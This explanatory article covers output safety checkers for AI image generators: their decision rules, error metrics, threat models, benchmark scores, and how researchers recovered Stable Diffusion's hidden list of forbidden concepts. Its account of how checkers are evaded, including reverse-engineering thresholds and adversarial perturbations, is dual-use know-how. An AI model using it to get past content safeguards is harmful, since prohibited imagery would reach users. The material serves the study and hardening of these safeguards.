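# How safety checkers for AI-generated images are evaded, and how they can be made harder to evade

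## What an output checker does and how its failures are measured

An output checker, also called a post-generation safety checker, is a classifier that inspects a generated picture before the user sees it and either passes or blocks it. Companies that offer image generation use these checkers to withhold sexual, violent, hateful and other prohibited pictures, usually alongside a prompt filter, which screens the user's text before the generator starts. *Mirage* (2026), a paper on attacks against output checkers, calls them an important last layer of enforcement.

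### One request, from prompt to picture

When someone types a description, called a prompt, into a hosted image service, a prompt filter checks it first. The simplest filters are word lists. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a benchmark of risky prompts, includes a list with 440 terms for logos, 202 for political figures and about 20 for most other categories. Other filters use a trained classifier. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes a language model that compares each request with the company's policies. If the filter flags the prompt, the service rejects the request before generating an image.

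Otherwise the prompt goes to the generator, which in most research on output checkers is a diffusion model. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, using the prompt to steer the result towards a picture that fits the words. Stable Diffusion, the open model that much of this research uses, works in a latent space, which is a compressed grid of numbers, instead of on pixels. In its first versions, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels corresponded to a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers in each, about a forty-eighth of the data. After the last denoising step, a separate network, the decoder, expands the grid into pixels.

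*InGuard* (2026) points out that common image classifiers run only after denoising has finished, so the service has already spent computing time on a picture it may throw away. A few experimental systems inspect half-finished images and can stop generation early. If the checker passes the picture, the service returns it; if not, the user gets a black square or an error message.

Some image generators, such as the one described in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), are autoregressive, meaning they produce a picture piece by piece in sequence, much as a language model produces text. This makes little difference to an output checker, which receives finished pixels either way.

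### Embeddings, CLIP and cosine similarity

Raw pixels are a poor basis for judging what a picture shows, because two photographs of the same dog can differ in every pixel. Many checkers therefore begin by converting the picture into an embedding, a list of usually hundreds of numbers. Pictures with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. An embedding is a point in a space with one dimension for each number, or an arrow from the origin to that point.

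To compare two arrows, most systems use the cosine of the angle between them, the cosine similarity:

cos θ = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator divides out the arrows' lengths, so that only direction counts. For example, for the two-number embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and each arrow has length 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96, which means the arrows point in nearly the same direction. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3), the products cancel and the similarity is 0.

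CLIP, a model from OpenAI, has an image encoder and a text encoder that map pictures and texts into one shared space. OpenAI trained the encoders so that a picture and its caption get similar embeddings. The embedding of a word such as "nudity" should therefore lie near the embeddings of pictures that show it. This lets a developer build a checker without collecting any prohibited pictures, by embedding a list of forbidden concepts and measuring how close each new picture comes to them. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) established from the code that the checker shipped with Stable Diffusion works this way, blocking any picture whose similarity to a stored concept exceeds a set threshold.

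Someone has to choose that threshold. A lower one catches more prohibited pictures but also blocks more harmless ones. No setting removes both kinds of error, because the two groups of pictures overlap in the embedding space.

### Why check the picture when the prompt has passed?

A prompt doesn't fully determine an image, because the result also depends on random noise and the generator fills in whatever the words leave open. CybersecAsia's *Generative AI chatbot found to autonomously generate violent images from benign prompts*, a summary of a 2026 BBC investigation, describes how researchers slightly altered a light-hearted prompt for ChatGPT's image generator and got violent and sexual images, though the altered prompts didn't explicitly ask for either. A filter that checks prompts for explicit requests would miss these, but the violence and sex are visible in the images.

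Users may also word a request to get past the prompt filter. OpenAI's *Sora 2* document, on the company's video generator, says output is checked to block violating videos when someone has circumvented the input blocks. Uploaded images are another way around the prompt filter, since an innocuous instruction can turn an innocuous photograph into something prohibited.

*CuRSE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of cultural blind spots in safety filters, reports the layers separately, which shows how much a second check adds. On one version of Stable Diffusion 3.5, the prompt filter passed 92.1% of an ordinary control set of prompts, the image filter passed 91.4%, and 83.6% got past both. If the two filters' mistakes were unrelated, about 84% would get past both. The image filter was therefore catching different cases from the prompt filter, as a second layer should, but not many of them. On culture-specific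 prompts, which less often carry the surface cues that filters pick up, 94.4% got past both.

### Hosted services and open weights

All of this assumes that the company runs the checker on its own machines, so users receive only what the company returns. With open weights, where the developer publishes the model's parameters for anyone to download, users run the whole pipeline themselves and can leave the checker out. The researcher who blogs as tuananhbui89 concludes that output checking suits closed services, where the operator can also update the checker quickly, but that on open models it is ineffective against anyone who doesn't want it.

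The companies that publish weights say much the same. On its *Stable Safety* page, Stability AI promises to filter prompts and outputs in the applications it hosts. For the models that it develops alone, it cites the removal of unsafe images from the training data. Black Forest Labs, the German maker of the FLUX models, concedes in *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) that others can run open models without the developer's oversight or appropriate safeguards, and that nobody can fully withdraw the copies if a flaw is found later.

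The only remaining safeguard is the licence. According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein] 4B Base* model card, users of the larger 9-billion-parameter models must run filters or review outputs by hand, while the company only encourages this for the 4-billion-parameter models. Black Forest Labs' *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* also require either content filters or a review before distribution. A business with a reputation to protect will probably comply. Someone generating illegal pictures on a home computer has no reason to comply and can run the model without a checker, so evasion of output checkers is mostly a problem for hosted services.

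### Misses, false alarms and the rarity of prohibited images

A checker can go wrong in two ways. A miss, or false negative, is a prohibited image that it passes. A false alarm, or false positive, is a permitted image that it blocks. Recall is the share of prohibited images that the checker blocks, and the false-alarm rate is the share of permitted images that it blocks. Precision looks at the matter from the other end: of all the images blocked, what share deserved it? The F1 score combines precision (P) and recall (R) into one number between 0 and 1, their harmonic mean:

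F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the smaller of the two. A checker therefore can't get a high F1 by blocking every image, which gives perfect recall but very low precision, or by blocking only the one image it rates most likely to be unsafe, which gives very low recall.

Precision depends on how common prohibited images are. If 1,000 of 1,000,000 generated images (0.1%) are prohibited, a checker with 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate blocks 950 of them. It also blocks 1% of the 999,000 permitted images, or 9,990. Of the 10,940 images it blocks, under 9% are prohibited.

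The F1 score in this example is about 0.16. On a benchmark of 1,000 prohibited and 1,000 permitted images, a common design, the same checker would block 950 of the prohibited images and 10 of the permitted ones, for an F1 of 0.97. Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is even less helpful here, because the checker scores 99.0% on the million images and a checker that blocked nothing would score 99.9%.

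The rates in this example are invented, but its volume of a million images is modest. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) puts the company's output at 4 billion images a week, or a million about every two and a half minutes. This scale is why operators worry so much about false alarms. In the example, cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise precision from under 9% to 49%, whereas raising recall to 100% would barely change it.

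OpenAI's published tests of GPT-4o's image generator show the trade-off between allowing unsafe output and refusing requests needlessly. On thousands of synthetic conversations, with prompt blocking and output blocking switched on, the system scored 0.969 for avoiding unsafe output and 0.899 for avoiding needless refusals. Letting the chat model refuse requests as well raised the first score by 0.006, to 0.975, and lowered the second by 0.069, to 0.830.

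Calculating any of these numbers also requires someone to decide which images are prohibited. For *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), two people independently labelled 400 generated images as safe or unsafe, then settled their disagreements by discussion. Their initial agreement was good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.786, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The Stable Diffusion checker agreed with the final labels on 59.0% of images, an academic classifier on 73.5% and a moderation API on 89.2%. Because agreement counts misses and false alarms together, these figures don't show which error the weaker checkers were making. They still matter because many papers use these checkers to score experiments.

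### Bypass rate and attack success rate

Studies of evasion need different measures because they test how often attempts succeed. The bypass rate is the share of attempts in which the checker passes the image, whatever the image shows. The attack success rate is the share in which the image passes and shows the prohibited content the attacker wanted.

The bypass rate alone overstates how well an attack works, because it also counts attempts in which the generator produced a harmless image instead of the prohibited one. OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT Images 2.5 show how much the bypass rate can differ from the attack success rate. OpenAI ran prompts written to produce violating images and sorted the results into safe images, blocked requests, and unsafe images that would have reached the user. The bypass rate is the share of results in the first and third groups, and the attack success rate is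 the share in the third group alone.

| Prompts (larger model) | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown | Bypass rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 78.1% | 1.09% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 10.9% | 0.52% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 88.1% | 0.36% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 89.8% | 2.86% |

Slightly fewer hateful images than sexual ones got through the safeguards, even though the bypass rate for hateful images was eight times as high. The blocked column covers the whole system, including requests refused before any image was generated, so it doesn't measure the output checker alone. The prompts were also designed to cause trouble, so they don't resemble ordinary traffic.

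Papers do not use the terms consistently, which makes their reported rates hard to compare. *Jailbreaking Safeguarded Text-to-Image Models via Large Language Models* (2025) counts any pass as a bypass, and notes that a model that blocks nothing would have a bypass rate of 1. *SneakyPrompt* (2023) counts a bypass only if the prohibited meaning survives, so its "bypass rate" is close to an attack success rate. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports both measures, but the filter it tests screens prompts, and it relies on two automatic image classifiers to determine whether a picture counts as unsafe. Unsafe images missed by those classifiers would make the reported success rate too low, and false alarms would make it too high.

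The measured failure rate also depends on how many images are generated per prompt. *Mind the Gap* reports success with one image per prompt and with four, where one unsafe image among the four is enough. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) uses ten images for each of 4,703 prompts and reports both the share of images that are unsafe and the share of prompts that yield at least one unsafe image. If each image had an independent 5% chance of being unsafe, the first figure would be about 5% and the second about 40%. The share of images is the better guide to what a typical request produces, and the share of prompts to what an attacker can get by trying repeatedly.

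Robust accuracy is measured in a different kind of test, in which the attacker changes the image itself. An adversarial perturbation is a change too small for people to notice, computed to change the classifier's answer. The perturbation budget, ε, limits how much any pixel value may change. On a scale from 0 to 255, a budget of 8/255 allows each value to change by at most 8. Robust accuracy is the share of correctly classified images that the checker still classifies correctly after the attack. If a checker gets 900 of 1,000 images right and still gets 630 of those right after the attack, its robust accuracy is 70%. Many papers divide by all 1,000 images and would report 63%. The figure holds only for the budget and attack used, and a stronger attack can lower it.

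### What an attacker may know and control

These rates mean little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows and can do. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the checker's weights and can calculate how to change each pixel to lower the checker's score. Anyone can do this with a published checker such as Stable Diffusion's. In the black-box setting, the attacker sees only the checker's decisions. *Mirage* says these may be just "accept" or "reject", with no access to the checker's design, parameters or threshold.

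Seeing a score falls between the two. If a service returned "0.71 sexual" with each rejection, an attacker could tell whether the latest attempt had come closer to passing than the one before, which a plain "blocked" would not show. Real services can reveal more than "blocked" but less than a score. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reproduces a rejection message that gives the stage of the block ("output") and the category ("sexual") but no score. An attacker can also practise on a substitute model, without querying the target, and hope that the result carries over. The operator then has no failed attempts to notice. *Jailbreaking Safeguarded Text-to-Image Models via Large Language Models* calls this a no-box attack.

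What the attacker controls matters just as much. Somebody who posts a finished picture to a social network can edit every pixel before the network's classifier checks it. The user of a hosted generator can't, because the picture goes straight from the decoder to the checker. That user can influence the pixels only through the generator, by writing the prompt and, where the service allows it, uploading an image. A result that assumes free control over pixels may therefore be informative about the classifier but much less so about the risk to a hosted service that uses it.

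## How output checkers reach a decision

Few companies publish the calculation their checkers use to judge a generated image. Stable Diffusion is the main exception. Its checker's code and weights are public, and the rule it applies is short enough to work through by hand.

### The Stable Diffusion checker's rule

The checker receives the finished picture but not the prompt. It adjusts the pixel values to match the range in CLIP's training data, then runs the picture through the image encoder of ViT-L/14, one of the larger versions of CLIP. This produces an embedding of 768 numbers, which the checker compares with 17 stored embeddings, one for each forbidden concept. The developers made the stored embeddings in advance by running a word or short phrase for each concept through CLIP's text encoder.

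Each concept has its own threshold, and the 17 thresholds that Rando and colleagues list run from 0.18 to 0.22. The checker blocks a picture if

cos(v, cᵢ) > tᵢ − a, for at least one i from 1 to 17

where v is the picture's embedding, cᵢ is the stored embedding of concept i, and tᵢ is that concept's threshold. The remaining term, a, makes the checker stricter for some pictures. It depends on three further embeddings, s₁ to s₃, which represent "special care" concepts and have thresholds u₁ to u₃:

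a = 0.01 if cos(v, sⱼ) > uⱼ for at least one j from 1 to 3; otherwise a = 0

Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.185 to a concept whose threshold is 0.19. The checker would normally allow it, but if the picture also matches a special care concept, the threshold drops to 0.18 and the checker blocks it. All three special care concepts refer to children, so the checker applies a stricter standard for sexual content when a child seems to be in the picture.

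A special care match never blocks a picture by itself. If it did, the checker would withhold ordinary pictures of children. Published descriptions sometimes get this rule wrong. In *UnsafeBench*, a comparison of image safety classifiers, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) describe 20 sensitive concepts, any of which can trigger a block. Rando and colleagues explain the rule correctly in their main text, but the pseudocode in their appendix reverses it, applying the 0.01 when there is no special care match. The code, which Boykis (2022) reprints in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, follows the formulas above.

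The thresholds look low because CLIP's training pushed each picture closer to its own caption than to other captions but never required the two to coincide. Even a picture and an accurate caption usually have a similarity well below 0.5. The checker therefore treats a similarity of 0.2 as a match, although it corresponds to an angle of about 78 degrees. It only needs to detect whether a picture is closer to "nude" than harmless pictures are, and the difference may be only a few hundredths. Tightening a threshold by 0.01 is therefore a larger change than it looks, equal to a quarter of the gap between the lowest and highest of the 17 thresholds.

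So the exact thresholds matter a good deal, and the developers set them by hand. In *Add safety module functionality to readme*, posted on the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, natolambert calls them "hand-engineered" and gives no method for choosing them. Boykis, who had worked in content moderation, was struck that content safety in such an advanced system still depended on human judgement. A developer who wants a stricter filter can raise the starting value of `a`, which lowers all 17 thresholds, but this will also block more benign images, according to a comment in the code.

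The checker doesn't combine the results of its 17 comparisons. One match is enough to block a picture, while a picture that falls just short of every threshold passes, even though being fairly close to 17 sexual concepts at once is probably informative. There is also no middle outcome, such as sending a doubtful picture to a person. A tiny difference in score can therefore change the result, as Bumblebee, a software library that reimplements the checker in the programming language Elixir, shows. It uses the same 17 concepts, three special care concepts and 0.01 adjustment, but it doesn't round each score to three decimal places before testing it, as the original code does. Bumblebee therefore blocks a picture that exceeds a threshold by less than 0.0005, while the original lets it through.

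When the checker blocks a picture, it sets every pixel to zero and shows a general warning with advice to try a different prompt or random seed. The code calculates a score for each concept, but the user sees only the warning. Boykis got a black square instead of a picture of dolphins and could only guess which concept the picture had matched.

### Recovering the hidden list

Anyone who downloaded the checker in 2022 got its 20 stored embeddings as lists of numbers, without the words behind them. The developers told Rando and colleagues that they hid the words to limit users' exposure to explicit content. natolambert said on Hugging Face that another reason was to make reverse-engineering the filter less likely.

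Storing only the embeddings didn't keep the words secret for long. CLIP's text encoder is public and always gives the same phrase the same embedding, so a guess is easy to check. Rando and colleagues encoded the 10,000 most common English words, along with public lists of profanities, body parts and popular Reddit forums, and compared the results with the stored embeddings. If a candidate's similarity to a stored embedding was 1, they had found the word.

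People recover weak passwords in much the same way from hashes, the scrambled forms in which websites store them. A list of forbidden concepts is easy to recover because there are few plausible candidates. CLIP also makes the search easier than a real hash would, because it gives similar phrases similar embeddings, while a good hash turns similar passwords into unrelated strings. With CLIP, a wrong guess that is close to the right phrase still shows a high similarity. High similarities for single words helped the researchers guess some of the two-word phrases. Running the word list took about a minute on one graphics card.

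The search recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly. For the other two, the best guesses had similarities of 0.93 and 0.95 to the stored embeddings. After the paper came out, Rando and colleagues learned that a plain-text list of the concepts was already in a repository belonging to LAION, a group that publishes large image datasets. Nothing in the repository indicated that Stable Diffusion used the list, and the developers hadn't mentioned it when asked publicly what the concepts were. The list confirmed that the search had worked, but it has five special care concepts while the checker uses three, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference.

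All 17 concepts concern sex or nudity, so the checker has no concept of violence to compare a picture with. Several of them, including "nsfw" (not safe for work), "18+" and "uncensored", don't name anything visible. They probably work because people attach these labels to sexual pictures on the web, which is where CLIP's training pictures and text came from.

Rando and colleagues argue that the developers should have documented all this. Their main complaint is that, without the list, companies building products on Stable Diffusion couldn't tell what the checker ignored or whether they needed to add their own filter. The researchers also worry that someone could use a list of unreadable concepts for censorship. They cite a principle of computer security, dating back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, that a system shouldn't depend on the secrecy of its parts. They want developers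 to publish their filters' known failures and keep that record up to date, as the software industry does with security flaws, and to name a contact for people who find new ones.

They concede that sparing users explicit words is a valid aim, but a content warning above the list would have achieved it. The argument that secrecy prevents reverse-engineering is even weaker when the weights are public. An attacker can work directly with the 17 stored embeddings without knowing what they stand for, whereas a developer needs that information to decide whether to add a violence filter. The secrecy therefore hindered honest users more than attackers.

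In closed services, however, secrecy may slow attackers down, because outsiders can't download the embeddings to search them. Rando and colleagues still criticise it because a hidden list could conceal censorship. They also point out that the Stable Diffusion team added its checker only three days before the model's public release. They think removing sensitive images from the training data would probably prevent far more misuse than any output filter.

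The checker had no model card, the standard summary of a model's purpose and limits, when Rando and colleagues examined it in September 2022. CompVis' later *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* has "More information needed" in place of a description, a developer and a licence.

### Checkers that learn from labelled images

Stable Diffusion's developers built their checker using only words, with the 17 phrases defining what is prohibited. Most other checkers learn what is prohibited from labelled pictures. The table covers the best-known checkers and largely follows Qu and colleagues' descriptions.

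| Checker | Input | Training data | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's checker | CLIP image embedding | No labelled images: 17 phrases and hand-set thresholds | Pass or block |
| LAION's NSFW detector | CLIP image embedding | Part of LAION-400M, a collection of web images | Score from 0 to 1 for sexual content |
| MultiHeaded | CLIP image embedding | 800 labelled AI-generated images | Separate verdicts on sexual, violent, shocking, hateful and political content |
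| Q16 | CLIP image embedding | 2,941 images with moral ratings | Morally positive or negative |
| NudeNet classifier | Pixels | About 160,000 automatically labelled images | Explicit or not |
| NudeNet detector | Pixels | Images with body regions marked | Location and type of each exposed region |
| Multimodal judge | Pixels and a written policy | General images and text, sometimes with policy examples added | Text that software converts into a verdict |

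MultiHeaded is a set of linear probes, and a linear probe is about the smallest addition that anyone can make to CLIP. The encoder stays as it is. Training adjusts only a list of weights, w, with one weight for each number in the embedding, and a constant, b:

score = σ(w · v + b)

The function σ converts the result to a score between 0 and 1, and the operator chooses the threshold at which to block. For an embedding of 768 numbers, a probe has only 769 values to learn, which helps explain why 800 images were enough for MultiHeaded's developers. A probe also adds up evidence, so many weak signs of prohibited content can together raise an image's score above the threshold. This can't happen in Stable Diffusion's checker, because its 17 tests are separate.

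Qu and colleagues also list LAION's detector as a linear probe, but according to NVIDIA's *NSFW Classifier* documentation, it is strictly speaking a multilayer perceptron, a small neural network, on top of the same ViT-L/14 embeddings that Stable Diffusion's checker uses. It can therefore draw a curved boundary between safe and unsafe pictures, while a linear probe can draw only a flat one. LAION used the detector to score the pictures in its own datasets. NVIDIA now offers it to developers for the same purpose, since it needs very little extra computation once a system has computed the embeddings.

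Q16 uses learned prompts. Its developers began by embedding two ordinary sentences, one describing the image as positive and the other as negative. Training then adjusted the two embeddings to fit a set of labelled pictures, so they no longer correspond to any sentence a person could write. To judge a new picture, Q16 measures the cosine similarity of the picture's embedding to both and picks the closer one, so nobody has to set a threshold. This is equivalent to a linear probe without the constant b, because comparing the two similarities is the same as checking which side of a flat boundary the picture's embedding lies on.

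Q16's training labels came from the Socio-Moral Image Database, in which participants rated each picture from 1 (immoral or blameworthy) to 5 (moral or praiseworthy). *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023) reports that Q16 learned to treat an average rating below 2.5 as inappropriate. Qu and colleagues add that the positive examples were pictures rated above 3.5, so training left out the contested ones in the middle. Because the labels reflect people's moral judgments, Q16 covers a broad range of harms, including degradation and deception, without a written policy. But the database contains hardly any explicit nudity, and Schramowski found that Q16 did poorly on explicit nudity.

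All four of these checkers judge a picture by a CLIP embedding. If CLIP gives a harmless picture and a prohibited one nearly the same embedding, a checker will struggle to tell them apart, whether it compares that embedding with fixed phrases, learned prompts or learned weights. Running two such checkers together therefore adds less protection than running two that process the pixels differently.

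### Classifiers and detectors that work from pixels

NudeNet, a free tool for finding nudity, uses an Xception network as its classifier instead of CLIP. Xception is a type of convolutional network, which detects small visual patterns such as edges and combines them into larger shapes. The classifier had to learn from its training images what CLIP-based checkers get from the encoder, and its developers used about 200 times as many images as MultiHeaded's developers. A program labeled the images, so the classifier may also have learned the program's mistakes.

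NudeNet's other component, the detector, marks where it finds exposed body regions in a picture and labels each one. The operator can then decide which regions matter, so a hospital and a children's game could use the same detector with different rules. Schramowski counted only exposed genitalia as inappropriate and allowed other provocative pictures, a distinction that a single explicit-or-not label wouldn't allow. But the detector's list of body regions is fixed, so it can't be used to enforce a policy on anything else.

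Researchers often write "NudeNet" without making clear whether they mean its classifier or its detector. Qu and colleagues tested the classifier, so their results don't apply to a service that runs the detector.

Researchers often combine NudeNet with Q16 and count a picture as unsafe if either flags it. Qu and colleagues describe this as common practice. Schramowski used the combination because Q16 is weak on nudity, and rejected Stable Diffusion's own checker because of its high false-positive rate. So when a paper reports the share of "inappropriate" images a generator produced, the figure often covers pictures that resemble those a group of volunteers found immoral, plus pictures with nudity. This is a reasonable measure for research, but it isn't the same as any company's content policy.

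### Judges that read a written policy

A multimodal judge takes both the picture and a written instruction, such as a definition of hateful imagery followed by a request to classify the picture as safe or unsafe. An operator can therefore add a rule by editing the instruction. Adding a rule to a linear probe requires collecting and labelling new pictures, and adding one to Stable Diffusion's checker requires finding a phrase and a threshold that work.

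Using a general-purpose model in this way takes extra steps. Qu and colleagues asked each of three models about every image with three different instructions and took a majority vote. The first instruction asked whether the image was safe, and the second added the definitions from OpenAI's content policy. The third also told the model to forget its own definition of unsafe images, in case it was still applying standards from its training instead of the policy it was given. Because the models sometimes answered in long sentences, a smaller language model sorted the answers into safe, unsafe and uncertain. The researchers counted refusals as unsafe, assuming the image had triggered the model's own safeguards. About 0.1% of answers stayed uncertain, and the researchers assigned those at random.

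Developers can also train a judge to follow whatever policy they give it. Qu and colleagues did this with LLaVA, an open model that can answer questions about pictures. For each unsafe picture, they wrote two training examples. One paired the picture with a list of banned categories that included the picture's category, so the correct answer was "unsafe". The other left that category off the list, so the correct answer was "safe". A model can't get both right by memorising which pictures are bad, so it has to use the list.

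Judges aren't always independent of the older checkers. LLaVA uses CLIP's image encoder, so it may miss some of the same things CLIP misses, though it adds a language model that can reason about the encoder's output.

Cost used to be the main obstacle. Qu and colleagues found that checking 1,000 images with OpenAI's GPT-4V cost about $20 and took about 50 minutes, which they considered impractical for large datasets. At that price, checking the 4 billion images a week that OpenAI reports would cost $80 million a week.

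### What OpenAI and Google run on outputs

OpenAI still checks generated images with a judge, presumably one that costs far less to run. The system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 describes a "safety reasoning model", a multimodal model that OpenAI trained to reason about content policies and the intent of prompts. It checks the text and any uploaded pictures before generation, and the final image afterwards. The card for the previous version, ChatGPT Images 2.0, describes output blocking in the same words, so OpenAI has used this design since at least April 2026.

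The monitor also applies a special policy on biological risks to every output. Such a policy would be hard to write as a list of concepts for CLIP, because a laboratory protocol laid out as an infographic looks harmless, and a checker would have to read and understand it to flag it. OpenAI also feeds the monitor's analysis into the signals it uses to spot continuing misuse, has human reviewers help with enforcement, and suspends some accounts.

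OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (September 2025) describes several checkers for video. After generation, a reasoning monitor runs alongside dedicated classifiers for child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's safety models also process transcripts of the audio and written descriptions of the scenes.

These documents explain where the checks sit and what kind of model performs them, but they omit most of what Rando and colleagues could read from Stable Diffusion's code. In the Images 2.5 card, OpenAI doesn't give the monitor's architecture, blocking threshold or false-alarm rate. It also doesn't say whether the monitor reads the prompt again when judging the finished picture, which could help it interpret an ambiguous image. On biological risks, OpenAI says that precision and recall are comparable to those of its text-based systems but gives neither number.

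OpenAI does publish more about a checker that it expects others to use. In November, it released a model card for its classifier of child sexual abuse images, with sections on architecture, training data, evaluation and known limitations (OpenAI, 2026).

Google Cloud's developer documentation distinguishes three ways a request to its Gemini image models can be refused. A filter may block the prompt, and the response then includes a reason. A filter may block the generated image, and the response then carries a code such as IMAGE_SAFETY or IMAGE_PROHIBITED_CONTENT. Or the model itself may decline in writing, and the response ends with the code STOP. Anyone measuring bypass rates needs to distinguish them, because a script that looked only for the blocking codes would count a written refusal as a pass. The documentation also includes a table that matches numerical support codes to categories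 of harm, so developers can learn more about why a request was blocked than Boykis could about the dolphins.

It is less clear what kind of classifier produces these codes. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026) lists "safety filtering" among its product-level mitigations but doesn't describe the filter. For more on safety, it refers readers to the card for the underlying Gemini 3 Flash model.

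Google gave developers finer controls in Imagen, its older family of image models. According to Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen*, the filters assessed prompts, uploads and generated images for categories such as violent, sexual, derogatory and toxic content. Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* explains that customers could choose how strictly to filter and request rounded safety scores for both input and output. These scores help an honest developer see why the filter blocked a picture, but they would also help an attacker unless the developer hid them from end users. Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, lists all Imagen models as deprecated, with shutdowns starting as early as June 2026, and directs developers to the Gemini image models.

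Each company that hosts an open-weight model, such as those in Black Forest Labs' FLUX family, chooses which checker to run. The developer's documents therefore aren't enough to determine which checker runs on a given picture, and two sites offering the same generator may block quite different images.

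## Prohibited content that checkers were not built to recognise

A checker can only block the categories that its developers gave it. If a service prohibits pictures of suicide but runs a checker trained only to detect nudity, the checker will pass a picture of a suicide even when it works as designed. The user doesn't need to disguise the prompt or alter any pixels. This kind of miss is easy to overlook because the checker can do well on every test of the content it was built to detect.

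The checker's score doesn't reveal such content either. If a classifier has only two labels, "explicit" and "not explicit", the second covers both a bowl of fruit and a beheading, so a very low score on a gory picture means only that the picture probably isn't pornographic. Lowering the threshold won't fix this, because gory pictures are unlikely to score higher than pictures of fruit, and a threshold low enough to catch them would block most harmless pictures too.

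Content policies cover far more than nudity. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both text and images, has separate categories for violent, sexual, hateful and disturbing pictures, among others. It notes that commercial rules also restrict sexual imagery, graphic violence and self-harm separately. Stable Diffusion's checker, with its 17 sexual concepts, covers only sexual imagery.

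### UnsafeBench's categories and scores

Qu and colleagues built UnsafeBench to test image classifiers against a whole content policy. They took 11 categories from OpenAI's rules for DALL·E, its image generator at the time. They turned the definitions into search terms and had a language model suggest more, for 158 in total. They searched LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion captioned web images, and Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated pictures. After removing duplicates, they had 12,932 images.

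Three of the researchers labelled the images. Two independently marked each image as safe, unsafe or unusable, and the third decided where they disagreed. They then gave each unsafe image one category, choosing the main one if several fitted. After they removed unusable images, such as blurry ones, 10,146 remained, of which 4,048 were unsafe. The labellers' agreement was only moderate, at 0.47 on Fleiss' kappa, which works like Cohen's but allows for more than two labellers. Some of the "errors" in the results are therefore probably cases where reasonable people would differ.

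The researchers tested eight classifiers: the five specialised ones described earlier (Q16, MultiHeaded, NudeNet's classifier, LAION's detector and Stable Diffusion's checker) and three general-purpose models, LLaVA, InstructBLIP and GPT-4V. They read each specialised classifier's documentation and training data to decide which categories it covered, and reported its scores only for those. They assumed the general-purpose models covered every category.

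This means that the misses described at the start of this section don't lower anyone's score. They show up as blank cells in the results. Stable Diffusion's checker, for example, has a score for sexual content and ten blanks. The dataset's counts give an idea of what the blanks hide: only 683 of the 4,048 unsafe images are mainly sexual, so a flawless checker for sexual content could miss 83% of the unsafe images. (The 83% reflects what the researchers searched for, and real requests will have a different mix.)

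The table gives the best F1 score in each category. Its last column, calculated from the dataset's counts, shows the F1 score of a program that blocks every image.

| Category | Unsafe images | Best F1 | Best classifier | F1 from blocking everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 683 of 1,054 | 0.847 | GPT-4V | 0.786 |
| Shocking | 594 of 1,151 | 0.839 | GPT-4V | 0.681 |
| Illegal activity | 448 of 859 | 0.780 | GPT-4V | 0.686 |
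| Political | 487 of 831 | 0.780 | GPT-4V | 0.739 |
| Violence | 406 of 960 | 0.738 | GPT-4V | 0.594 |
| Harassment | 209 of 933 | 0.681 | GPT-4V | 0.366 |
| Deception | 281 of 809 | 0.673 | GPT-4V | 0.516 |
| Self-harm | 185 of 994 | 0.590 | GPT-4V, LLaVA | 0.314 |
| Health | 279 of 769 | 0.575 | LLaVA | 0.532 |
| Spam | 316 of 796 | 0.537 | GPT-4V | 0.568 |
| Hate | 160 of 990 | 0.533 | Q16 | 0.278 |

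Qu and colleagues conclude that classifiers detect sexual and shocking images much better than hateful ones. The last column makes this less certain, because F1 rises with the share of images that are prohibited, which is 65% in the sexual category but only 16% in the hate category. A checker that blocked every image would have an F1 of 0.786 on sexual content, about the same as Stable Diffusion's checker (0.785), and would beat every classifier tested on spam.

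The error rates for hate are more informative than the F1 scores. Q16, which had the highest F1, missed 30.6% of hateful images and wrongly flagged 16.6% of safe ones. GPT-4V, the runner-up, missed less than half as many hateful images (14.4%) but wrongly flagged 42.5% of safe ones, which lowered its F1 to 0.423. If GPT-4V made errors at the same rates on the sexual category, which has a different mix of safe and unsafe images, its F1 there would be 0.82, close to the 0.847 it actually got. Much of its apparent weakness on hate may therefore come from the composition of the dataset. Even so, it missed one hateful image in seven, and a false-alarm rate above 40% would make it unusable in a real service.

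### Newer models on the same test

All eight classifiers date from 2023 or earlier. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to an update. It tests newer open models on nine of the 11 categories and trains its own model, SafeGuard-VL. The table compares some of the paper's F1 scores with GPT-4V's.

| Model | Violence | Hate | Self-harm | Sexual |
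|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V (2023) | 0.738 | 0.423 | 0.590 | 0.847 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.691 | 0.245 | 0.553 | 0.355 |
| QwenGuard-7B | 0.500 | 0.263 | 0.596 | 0.512 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 0.575 | 0.241 | 0.150 | 0.729 |
| SafeGuard-VL | 0.705 | 0.506 | 0.552 | 0.890 |

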